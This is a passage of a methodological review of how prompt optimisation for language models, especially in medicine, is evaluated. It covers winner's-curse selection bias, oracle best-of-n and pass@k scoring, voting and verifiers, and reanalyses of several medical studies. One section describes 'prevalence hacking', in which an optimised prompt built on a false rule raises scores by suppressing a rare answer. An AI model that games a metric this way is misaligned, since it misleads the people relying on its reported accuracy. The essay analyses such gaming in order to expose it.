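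Zhang and colleagues tested this with eleven small open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark. They optimised prompts with random search and DSPy, and compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the shortlist's highest score on the whole evaluation set. Measured against a reference value for the weighted shortlist, the highest score was too high by an average of 3.1 points on maths and 1.9 on law with random search, and by 1.4 and 1.0 points with DSPy.

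An error of this size can change which prompt someone decides to use. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths with its default prompt. The best candidate from one DSPy search scored 21.4%, which suggests switching to it, but the reference value for the shortlist was 19.3%, slightly below the default's score. In 109 of 176 combinations of model, subject, optimiser and budget, the highest score agreed with the reference about whether tuning had helped, while SIREN agreed with it in 167.

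These comparisons make the winner's curse look bigger than it was. The weights come from

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_k$ is candidate $k$'s accuracy as a number between 0 and 1. Accuracies on that scale differ too little to produce very different weights. If one candidate scores 30% and another 40%, they get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate may beat the average because it really is better.

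Some of the 1 to 3 points reflected real merit. Zhang and colleagues reran complete searches on law questions with one model, Qwen3-8B, and tested the results on questions not used for selection. The single best candidate beat the weighted mixture by 0.35 points in one experiment and 0.8 in another, though these differences are small and very uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compared each method with its own target. By this measure, the highest score was only 0.22 points too high, and both methods were right about the value of tuning in 165 of 176 cases. But this comparison probably errs in the other direction, because it treats the candidates' observed scores on the full evaluation set as their true accuracies and so counts any luck in those scores as accuracy.

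A simulation avoids both difficulties because the true accuracies are known. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, the highest score exceeded the true accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and the usual 95% confidence interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. A builder who plans to use one prompt would do better to score it on new questions than to report SIREN's average, which describes a mixture rather than that prompt.

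### Wrong answer keys and a forbidden answer

A held-out test can confirm that a prompt scores better without explaining why. To investigate the reasons, Melcer and colleagues gave textual-gradient optimisers wrong answers to learn from. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, with 30 training questions and 50 selection questions per task. If written feedback worked like a gradient, learning from wrong answers should have made the prompts worse.

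Melcer and colleagues found that wrong training answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. For searches that adopted every prompt rewrite, they had 30 runs per setting and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. For searches that tested rewrites on selection questions, they had only five runs and a 12% chance of detecting one, so those results provide very little evidence about whether wrong answers reduce accuracy.

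Their explanation is that the feedback mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping an answer short enough to finish, and seldom passes on anything specific to one question. Consistent with this, accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one. This is mildly reassuring about AutoMedPrompt, whose critic may have seen some of the selection questions.

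Correct answers may matter more at the selection stage. In an exploratory comparison on the arithmetic task, using wrong answers to choose among prompts did lower accuracy, though this again rests on five runs per setting. In another experiment, on the logic puzzles, testing five rewrites per round on the selection set gave a significant advantage over adopting every rewrite, but testing one per round did not. The benefit therefore seems to come more from choosing among several candidates than from blocking bad ones, and AutoMedPrompt tests one rewrite at a time.

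One prompt did particularly well on the logic puzzles, in which some characters lie and others tell the truth. The model must determine whether each of three characters is truthful, and occasionally the correct answer is "unknown" because the clues don't settle it. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately. The section that mattered was an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, based on the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers.

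This rule is false. It came from a language model acting as critic without the answer key, which wrongly insisted that three characters were all truthful when the clues left one undetermined. The rule still raised accuracy, because "Unknown" is rarely the right answer and Claude usually gave it when it had given up on a puzzle too soon. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". A held-out test doesn't expose it, since "Unknown" is just as rare in the test set.

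An optimiser could gain on PubMedQA in the same way, by discouraging "maybe", which is the right answer to roughly 55 of the 500 test questions. Suppose Llama 3 first answered "maybe" to 120 questions and was right on 20 of them. A prompt that made it always choose "yes" or "no" would lose those 20. If it then answered 75 of the other 100 correctly, the net gain would be 55 questions, or 11 points, the same as AutoMedPrompt's gain on PubMedQA.

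These numbers are invented, and the idea remains untested because Wu and colleagues don't break down their results by label. Accuracy on "maybe" questions before and after optimisation would be informative, though noisy, with a standard error of 6 or 7 points on 55 questions. Doctors would have reason to care about the result, because "maybe" signals weak evidence.

### Gains for the worst-served group

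Balanced accuracy, which calculates accuracy separately for each correct answer and averages the results, can help detect a prompt that merely favours the common answer. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used it to study prompts meant to help the group a model serves worst. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B. They compared a starting prompt with the final prompts of several optimisers, including GEPA and ProTeGi, and with eleven one-line edits that changed only the instruction for cases the model was unsure about.

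The best of 36 prompts improved the worst group's balanced accuracy by 1.9 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the identities they mention. Marchenko and Somov calculated that the best of 36 useless prompts would gain 2.7 points on average. The prompts changed how readily the model called a comment toxic, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set of about 3,600 comments. The luck here came from the researcher's choice of the best prompt by test score after the optimisers had finished.

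Other gains in the same study were real, but the usual way of reporting could hide them. In a test of toxic comments in six languages, Gemma did worst on Amharic. One prompt raised balanced accuracy there by 6.1 points, more than a change of strictness alone achieved. German then became the worst language, so the score for the worst group rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was larger than chance could explain. But when Marchenko and Somov split its test examples into ten random groups, the groups were so small that all 17 previously significant gains lost their significance, although the prompts were as good as before.

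Four optimised prompts had significantly helped Gemma's worst group, but none of the gains held when Marchenko and Somov ran the prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Both models were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompt. A prompt from the optimiser APE significantly lowered accuracy on both, and GEPA's prompt did so on GPT-4o-mini. Luck in the original selection could explain the gains disappearing, but not the significant losses, so these prompts were probably tuned to behaviour that the other models don't share with Gemma.

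## Choosing the best response when the answer is known

Researchers can use an answer key to choose among responses as well as among prompts. AutoMedPrompt's appendix raises the question of whether Wu and colleagues chose responses this way. It prints one example from each question set, with Llama 3's responses to the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, followed by a response labelled "AutoMedPrompt (Best Response)" and the correct answer. As printed, the best response matches the key in all three examples, and none of the nine baseline responses does.

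Wu and colleagues don't explain how many responses they drew or what made one the best. The label might only mean the best of the four on the page. The examples are illustrations, and nothing shows that the accuracy table was calculated by picking the best of several responses. They left two rival methods out of the nephrology test partly because running each question several times cost too much, so they probably ran AutoMedPrompt only once per question rather than choosing from several responses.

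### What the three examples get right

The question in the PubMedQA example is "Does early migraine treatment shorten time to headache peak and reduce its severity?" Patients who took their medicine within 15 minutes reached the worst of the headache after 1.9 hours on average, against 8.9 hours for those who waited at least four hours, but their headaches were no milder at the peak. The AutoMedPrompt response begins with "Yes" for the first half of the question, then continues with "but no" for the second. The label is "yes", so a script that takes the first match marks this response right, while one that takes the last match would mark it wrong.

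The zero-shot and few-shot responses were both "No", which is arguably the more logical answer because the question asks whether early treatment does both things. The chain-of-thought response reports the same two findings as the best response but, as printed, stops before giving a yes or no. The optimised prompt may only have changed how Llama 3 reduced a mixed result to one word, so the example doesn't show that the prompt helped the model understand the study.

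First-match extraction is also risky for multiple-choice questions, because medical terms often contain single capital letters, as in "hepatitis B" and "vitamin D". In the MedQA example, the correct option is C, "It is inhibited by protein kinase A activity". The letter C comes first in the AutoMedPrompt response, so the script reads the answer correctly. If Llama 3 had written the option without its letter, the script would have found the A in "protein kinase A" and recorded a wrong answer.

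The MedQA response has the right letter, but its diagnosis is probably wrong. The appendix summarises the patient as a 23-year-old woman with hereditary spherocytosis, an inherited weakness of the red blood cell's membrane, and all four responses use this diagnosis. But the question is about the main controlling enzyme in the affected biochemical pathway, and hereditary spherocytosis comes from faulty structural proteins rather than a faulty enzyme pathway. The chain-of-thought response also mentions a family history of similar problems and echinocytes, which are red cells with spiky edges. These details fit pyruvate kinase deficiency better. That disease is a fault in glycolysis, the pathway by which red cells get energy from sugar, and option C describes one way the liver controls the main enzyme of glycolysis.

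This is an inference, because the appendix paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. If it is correct, Llama 3 picked the right letter but misdiagnosed the patient. Its explanation can't have led it to the letter in any case, because the model writes one token at a time and wrote the letter first. The zero-shot response got further with the biochemistry, naming glycolysis and the right enzyme, but it never chose an option. The NephSAP response is a single sentence recommending teriparatide, with no reasoning to check.

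Models can very often give right answers without proper support. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions by searching a database of hospital records. Half of the 2,016 test questions had no answer in the records. For example, one question was about the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium passed a certain level, but the hospital had given no insulin after that point. To succeed on these questions, a model had to report that there was no answer and to have retrieved the evidence for that. GPT-4.1 reported that there was no answer to 80.6% of them, but it had retrieved the evidence for only 35.3% of those reports. Its success rate was therefore 28.5%, whereas a script that checked only the final answer would have scored it at 80.6%.

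### The arithmetic of several attempts

If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, and $n$ attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all right}) = p^n.$$

Oracle best-of-n counts a question as correct if at least one attempt is right. Random guessing among four options scores 25% with one attempt and $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$ with five, which is nearly AutoMedPrompt's score on MedQA. With PubMedQA's three options, five random guesses would score 87%, higher than the record AutoMedPrompt set.

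| | One attempt | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing among four options | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |
| Model with a 60% chance on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Model with a 90% chance on half the questions and 30% on the rest | 60% | 92% | 30% |

Both models in the table are right 60% of the time, which is what a user who asks once would experience. The first model's oracle score is almost perfect, although the model answers only one question in twelve correctly every time. The second model has a lower oracle score because its answers vary less. A model that always got the same 60% of questions right would score 60% in every column. The gap between a model's oracle score and its ordinary accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much its answers vary, and such variation is not usually desirable in a medical adviser.

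Pass@k is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of $k$ attempts. All-of-k accuracy, or pass^k, is the share answered correctly in all $k$ attempts. Both equal average accuracy when $k$ is 1. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

To estimate them, a researcher runs each question $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the right answers, $c$. For that question,

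$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$. The formulas look at every possible group of $k$ attempts and count the groups with at least one right answer, or with nothing but right answers. The researcher then averages over all the questions.

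Suppose a model gets a question right in two of four runs, and $k$ is 2. Of the six possible pairs of runs, five contain at least one right answer, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Only one pair contains two right answers, so all-of-two accuracy is 1/6, or 17%. Squaring the observed success rate of 50% would instead give 25% for all-of-two accuracy. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because the observed rate varies by chance, and squaring adds more to the estimate when the rate is too high than it takes away when the rate is too low.

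### Gaps in repeated runs

Qiao and colleagues ran several models four times on all 2,016 questions. Each first-run figure below is the average of their published results for answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | First run | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 20.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 82.4% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 83.9% | 58.3% |

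Qwen3-235B solved four times as many questions in at least one run as it did in every run. GPT-5.4 and Gemini score almost the same on the oracle measure, which counts a question as solved if any run succeeds, but they differ by 14 points when all four runs must succeed.

Temperature settings could explain part of that difference. Gemini and Qwen ran twice at temperature 0, where answers should vary little, and twice at 0.6, while GPT-5.4 ran four times at its service's default. Qiao and colleagues therefore describe the figures as summaries of these particular runs, not as estimates for one fixed temperature.

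If GPT-5.4 had had the same 67% chance of answering every question correctly, it would have solved about 99% of them at least once and 20% every time. The measured gap between those two shares is much narrower, because some questions were easy for it and others almost impossible. The gap is still wide enough to matter to a hospital, where a doctor would normally ask once and act on the reply.

Oracle selection can even rank models in the wrong order when it has more attempts to choose from. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared oracle selection with a majority vote, using 32 responses from each of two small models to each of 500 questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark.

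| Responses per question | Llama 3.1 8B, majority vote | Llama 3.1 8B, oracle | Qwen3 4B, majority vote | Qwen3 4B, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 68.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 76.4% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| 32 | 75.0% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 93.8% |

Qwen is 15 points more accurate with one response, but Llama has the higher oracle score with 16 or more. Llama's answers vary more, so at least one is correct on almost every question. Random guessing among four options would score higher than either model, because at least one of 32 guesses would be right 99.99% of the time.

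The same distortion can affect comparisons between prompts. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms from a website where people ask doctors questions. Each model received each case ten times with each prompt and had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary medical appointment or self-care. One prompt only defined these three choices. Another also told the model to look for similar typical cases and imagine how the usual decision would work out, as experienced people often do when they are uncertain.

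The second prompt raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 67.6%, a gain of 4.3 points. The share of cases that a model got right at least once in ten attempts rose from 73.1% to 82.2%, a gain of 9.1 points. Judging the prompt by the best of ten responses therefore makes the improvement look about twice as large as the gain in average accuracy.

With the plain prompt, for example, GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care in the 13 cases where two physicians had agreed that self-care was enough. With the new prompt it did so 43.8% of the time, so it was right at least once on many more cases. Its average accuracy rose by 8 points and its at-least-once score by nearly 18. But people who sent it the same description could now get conflicting advice more often. Kopka and Feufel avoided overstating the benefit by making average accuracy their main outcome. They reported the at-least-once figure as "technical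 accuracy", meaning whether a model could produce the correct advice at all.

Small models can have a large gap between average and all-of-k accuracy on MedQA. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B averaged 70.1% but gave the correct answer at least nine times out of ten on only 47% of the questions. On general-knowledge questions at the same temperature of 0.7, the larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged 80.5% and was right at least nine times out of ten on 79%. It also gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on another 17%, so even an oracle would find few correct alternatives among its responses. If the Llama 3 70B behind AutoMedPrompt is similarly consistent, picking its best responses would add less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

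### The case for oracle scores

An oracle score can still be useful as an upper limit on how well a selector could do, because it shows how often the right answer appears among the responses. If the oracle score is barely above ordinary accuracy, a better selector can't help much, and researchers should try to improve the model instead. He and colleagues use the score in this way and warn that it is not the accuracy of any existing selector.

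In programming, a nearly perfect selector sometimes exists. A developer can generate ten programs, run them through good tests and keep one that passes. A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A patient's diagnosis has no equivalent test that runs in a second, and if a decisive laboratory result were already available, there would be less need to ask the model.

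The argument is even weaker for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option. A model that writes a long program that passes every test has probably solved the problem, but one that picks the correct option once in 32 attempts may know nothing about the disease. The upper limit is still mathematically correct, but it can be so loose that it is little evidence of hidden medical knowledge.

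The answer key is better used during training, when researchers do have the answers. Qiao and colleagues had models attempt each training question eight times, then trained them further on their successful attempts and on contrasts between successes and failures. After three rounds, Qwen3 14B's success rate on separate test questions, with one attempt each, rose from 42.4% to 57.1% for answerable questions and from 34.7% to 46.7% for unanswerable ones. However, the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 ended up worse on unanswerable questions than when they started. The researchers didn't use the key to choose among test responses, so these scores show what a user would get.

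### Choosing without the key

A majority vote is the simplest selector that works without an answer key, so anyone can use it on a new question. The model answers the question several times, and the program returns the most frequent answer. This method, also called self-consistency, takes several times as much computation as a single answer.

Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most likely answer, and hurts when a particular wrong answer is more likely. Both effects occur in the model that has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and 30% on the rest, if its wrong answers to each question all fall on the same option. A vote among five responses raises its accuracy on the easier half from 90% to 99%, but lowers it on the harder half from 30% to 16%. Overall accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, although oracle selection from the same responses would give 92%. If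 the wrong answers were spread evenly over three options, the right answer would be the most likely one even on the harder half, and voting would help there too.

In the MMLU experiment, voting among 32 responses raised Llama's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the gain possible with an oracle. Voting did not improve Qwen's accuracy. Llama was slightly more accurate with 16 votes than with 32, but with only 500 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

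The gains on MedQA look smaller still. Pinhanez and colleagues don't report voting as a separate method, but they report how often the correct answer was the most frequent among ten responses. The table uses those figures for four models at temperature 0.7. Ties count as correct, which slightly favours voting.

| Model | Average accuracy of one run | Right at least nine times in ten | Majority vote of ten |
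|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.0% | 42% | 57% |
| BioMistral 7B | 32.9% | 7% | 33% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 28.9% | 2% | 23% |

The best model gained about 2 points, and the weakest lost about 6. These models gave their answer letter before any reasoning, so voting might help models that reason first more.

A verifier scores each response by how likely it is to be correct. The program then returns the highest-scoring response or holds a vote in which higher-scoring responses count more. The verifier can be a separate trained model, or the answering model can score its own responses. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used self-assessment in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*. They followed each response with "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" and took the model's probability of "Yes" as its confidence. Models are often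 overconfident, so the researchers first trained each one to match its confidence to how strongly its sampled answers agreed.

The comparison covered three small models and three tests, on maths problems, science questions and counting objects. With 16 responses, a majority vote beat a single answer in all nine combinations of model and test, by between 1.7 and 9.6 points. Picking the most confident response beat the vote in only one combination and tied with it in another. For the smallest model on the counting test, it scored 54.0%, compared with 61.2% for a single answer and 70.8% for the vote.

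The winner's curse may explain some of this. The highest of 16 confidence scores can belong to the response the model is most overconfident about. A vote depends less on one extreme score. When Huang and colleagues used confidence to weight the votes instead, the results ranged from 0.4 points worse than a plain vote to 2.6 points better.

He and colleagues found another reason why verifiers work less well than hoped. They trained simple predictors to judge from a model's internal activity, early in its reasoning, whether its final answer would be right. On logic puzzles, a randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 72% of the time. When both responses answered the same question, this fell to 52%, barely above chance. The predictors had mostly learned to recognise easy questions. That would help decide which questions to send to a human expert, but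 it doesn't help a selector choose among responses to one question, because they all share the same difficulty.

He and colleagues then trained a scorer on pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same question, comparing similar stages of the reasoning. It did better, picking a correct response from Qwen3 4B's 32 on 80.7% of school maths problems, while the weakest alternative scorer managed 55.3%. Since all the scorers chose from the same kind of responses, the choice of scorer alone could change accuracy by 25 points. They didn't compare their scorer with a majority vote on these tasks, so it's unclear whether the extra training was worthwhile. Their tests covered maths and logic, where a mistake in one step may be easier to detect than a missed diagnosis.

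A system can also use disagreement among responses to decide when not to answer. At temperature 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B answered 60% of the MedQA questions consistently and got 79% of those right. A clinic could accept the consistent answers and pass the other 40% of questions to a doctor, without needing the answer key. But about one in five of the consistent answers was still wrong, and consistency is a much weaker sign of a correct answer in a weaker model. At temperature 0.3, BioMistral 7B answered 75% of the questions consistently but got only about a third of those right.

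## Medical studies of prompt optimisation

Medical researchers raised accuracy through prompts alone before they used optimisers. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the best-known example, Medprompt, by hand and described it in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning* (2023). For each exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with worked reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most common answer.

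To check for overfitting, Nori and colleagues held out 20% of each question set as "eyes-off" data. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the ones used during development. A large overstatement of accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the check could easily miss an overstatement of about one percentage point, because a fifth of MedQA's test set is only about 255 questions.

Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMedLM*, applied similar techniques to Yi 34B, an open model with no medical training. On MedQA, accuracy rose in four steps:

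| Prompting method | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.4% |
| Random worked examples | 61.5% |
| The same, with reasoning | 66.6% |
| Similar examples, with reasoning | 69.5% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 72.6% |

The total gain of 14.2 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.4-point lead over Meditron 70B, the previous best open model, could be. The starting scores were also low. On PubMedQA, Yi 34B scored 53.4% with the plain prompt, which is less than a program that always answers "yes" would score. With the full method, it scored 77.3%.

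### Finding errors in medical notes

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) provides the best evidence that an optimised prompt can work on a different kind of medical text. A model reads a note that is either correct or contains exactly one wrong sentence, and has to decide which. One short example note lists high activity of a particular enzyme and gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria, when the right diagnosis is gout.

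The notes came from a Microsoft collection of MedQA exam cases with added errors and a University of Washington collection of real hospital notes to which annotators had added errors. Myles and colleagues ran GEPA on the exam-style notes only, using 2,189 to write prompts and 574 to choose among them. They then tested the chosen prompts on 597 other exam-style notes and 328 hospital notes.

| Model | Exam-style notes, before and after | Hospital notes, before and after |
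|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0% → 81.6% | 57.6% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2% → 70.0% | 53.4% → 67.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5% → 67.3% | 55.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% → 61.5% | 53.7% → 65.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2% → 64.2% | 53.0% → 57.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8% → 52.1% | 52.2% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1% → 52.1% | 51.8% → 50.0% |

The paper gives the spread over three runs for the starting prompt but no uncertainty for the optimised ones. Based on the standard error formula, GPT-5's gain is roughly 5 to 14 points on the exam-style notes and 8 to 22 on the hospital notes. Lucky selection can't explain the gain on the hospital notes, because none of them were used to choose the prompt. But each pairing of an answering model with a rewriting model had only one search, so the results don't show how much another search would gain.

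Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the starting prompt, Qwen3 32B flagged an error in 76.2% of the correct exam-style notes. The prompt GEPA found for GPT-5 includes the instruction "Be conservative" and a warning that acceptable variations in practice are not errors. After optimisation, both models raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors.

That is useful, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to apply to a hospital. Qwen3 32B flagged so many correct notes that it could only have scored 60.2% if nearly half or more of the exam-style notes contained an error. Where errors are rarer, most alerts could be false even with the better prompt.

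The starting prompt also suited GPT-5 unusually badly. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 75.0% on the hospital notes with the same prompt and no optimisation, slightly above the optimised GPT-5. Two doctors scored 76.0% and 77.2%. GEPA seems to have corrected a poor match between model and prompt. This helps anyone using GPT-5, but it is a smaller achievement than a 15-point gain suggests.

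GEPA also put medical facts into the prompt. One of them, that painful urination with no bacteria on a stain suggests chlamydia, is much like the MedQA question quoted at the start. Such facts probably help most on exam-style cases, so the general advice about false alarms is more likely to explain the gain on hospital notes.

### Five imaging tasks and three searches

Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Triage*, tested ten open models that accept images and text. They compared four optimisers from DSPy: GEPA, MIPROv2, a random search over sets of worked examples, and SIMBA, which edits instructions or examples and tests the edits on small batches. Each search used 500 training examples both to write prompts and to choose between them. They ran every search three times with different examples, which few medical studies do, and scored the results on separate test images.

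The averages below come from the published scores of the ten models. The measure varies by task, but higher is always better and 100 is perfect.

| Task (test examples) | Starting prompt | Random search | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about radiology images (451) | 41.8 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Endoscopy images (1,586) | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Chest X-rays (265) | 18.2 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
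| Skin tone (104) | 31.3 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Skin diagnosis (104) | 12.9 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 27.4 |

The paper's summary row lists different averages for the optimisers, such as 56.5 instead of 73.5 for SIMBA on skin tone, with no explanation.

Each optimised score for a single model has a ± figure, and some are very large. On skin tone, the smallest Qwen model scored 52.9 ± 36.0 after optimisation with MIPROv2. This is a 95% interval for the average over many searches, estimated from three. It is hard to estimate from three results how much searches vary, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. Here the standard deviation was about 14.5 points, so a hospital that ran the search once could easily get a score near 40 or 67. Another entry, 27.6 ± 72.4, has a lower limit below zero.

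A small ± doesn't always mean a score is reliable, either. On the chest X-rays, the score 20.4 ± 0.0 appears six times, for three different models. A likely reason is that the models gave the same answer to nearly every X-ray. Singhvi and colleagues suggest instead that repeated searches converged on similar prompts, but that would be unlikely to give different models identical scores. The ± figures also leave out variation from the choice of test images, because all three searches used the same ones. With 104 images, that variation adds a standard error of up to 5 points.

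Even so, many of the gains look solid. In 32 of the 50 combinations of model and task, the best optimiser's whole interval lies above the starting score. This count is slightly inflated because the best of the four optimisers is chosen by test score.

The headline result, a median relative improvement of 53%, relies on the same choice. It also expresses gains as a percentage of the starting score, which makes improvements from low starting scores look very large. MedGemma 4B went from 1.9% to 65.7% on skin tone, an increase of 3,358%, which the paper describes as going from "near-random to clinically meaningful". But with only three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%. Five of the ten models scored below 17% with the starting prompt, and one scored zero.

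Models that do so much worse than guessing are probably answering in a form that the scoring program rejects. The three possible answers were the codes "12", "34" and "56", each covering two neighbouring skin types on a six-point scale. One of GEPA's optimised prompts explains these codes at length, so much of the gain on skin tone may have come from explaining the answer format.

MedGemma is also the only one of the ten models with medical training. All four optimisers lowered its average score on three of the five tasks: the radiology questions, endoscopy images and chest X-rays. The paper's text mentions only one case in which the starting prompt beat every optimiser, but its results table contains five.

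### Searches with 20 labelled cases

Expert labels are expensive, so clinical projects often have far fewer than 500. ArchEHR-QA, a public competition, gave each team 20 labelled cases. Each case contained a patient's question and an extract from the hospital notes. A system had to answer the question in at most 75 words and cite the sentences that supported its answer. The organisers kept the answers to 100 more cases hidden and scored the entries themselves.

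*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Bogireddy, Majeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4.1 system that came second in the shared task. The team used MIPROv2 to optimise one prompt for finding evidence and another for writing the answer. The system scored 51.5 on the hidden cases, compared with 41.9 for a prompt with two hand-picked examples and 30.7 for a short instruction alone.

Bogireddy and colleagues give no interval for these gains, and the gains are not entirely due to the optimised prompts. The final system also ran the evidence step five times and kept the sentences selected in at least three runs. Without a score for the optimised prompts alone, readers can't tell how much this vote added.

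The system also cited many more sentences. With the short instruction, GPT-4.1 cited 21.9% of the essential sentences, and 71.6% of its citations were essential. The final system cited 63.8% of the essential sentences, but only 55.4% of its citations were essential. The competition's score rewards this trade-off, but a doctor checking the citations might prefer a different balance.

The team entered again the next year and extended MIPROv2 to four subtasks (*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). The organisers again supplied 20 development cases, this time with 147 test cases (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026).

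In *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) also optimised prompts on 20 cases, and tested them on 125 other conditions. The prompts had models write templates listing what a family doctor should tell a specialist when asking for advice. OpenAI's o3 covered 92.2% of the items in the experts' templates, but its templates were 2.58 times as long. When they were limited to the experts' length, coverage fell to 60.4%.

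Testing on held-out cases protects this result from lucky selection, but not from the grader's biases. Another copy of o3 judged which items matched in both the search and the final test, so a prompt that exploited its weaknesses would have scored well in both. McCoy and colleagues reduced this risk by having three doctors check the grader, and the doctors fully agreed with 94.1% of its matches. The paper doesn't compare the optimised prompts with the starting ones, so it can't show that optimisation improved performance.

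### When a plain prompt understates a model

Most of the problems so far make a system look better than it is. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that public rankings can also underestimate a model, because they usually test every model with one plain prompt that may suit some models badly.

They tested six models on seven question sets, four of them medical. MedCalc-Bench requires a calculation from a patient's notes, Medec is the exam-style error detection task mentioned earlier, and HeadQA and MedBullets consist of exam questions. Two optimisers, MIPROv2 and a random search over worked examples, wrote prompts from training questions and chose among them using 100 separate questions (62 for MedBullets). Neither had access to the test questions.

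The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores.

| Medical question set (test questions) | Plain prompt | Told to reason step by step | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench (1,000) | 17.6% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Medec (597) | 59.0% | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| HeadQA (1,000) | 86.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| MedBullets (308) | 63.8% | 69.1% | 68.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which needs no prompt search. MIPROv2's prompts also include step-by-step reasoning, and everything else in them added about 0.2 points on average. Comparing an optimised prompt only with a plain one can therefore make the optimiser seem responsible for a gain that one extra instruction would have produced. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy in Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment.

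On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the plain prompt (34.0% to 21.0%). With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. Aali and colleagues count this as a change in the ranking, but the 0.6-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. The disappearance of the 13-point gap supports their argument much better than the new order does.

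They also picked each model's best prompt by its test score, so some of the reported gain is luck. The effect on the averages was small. Across all seven sets, the best prompts gained about 6 points, compared with 5.7 for step-by-step reasoning alone. Each optimiser ran only once, so the intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test questions. The intervals in Prompt Triage cover only the variation between searches, and a full account of uncertainty would need to include both.

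A plain prompt can also understate the value of medical training. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma, the general model Google built it from. MedGemma led by 4.6 points when both models answered directly, and by 15.7 points when each gave five reasoned answers and took a majority vote. The confidence intervals for the two leads did not overlap.

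Researchers can avoid both understating and overstating a model's performance by giving every model the same prompt search budget and testing the chosen prompts on questions not used in the search.

### The same 100 patients for choosing and reporting

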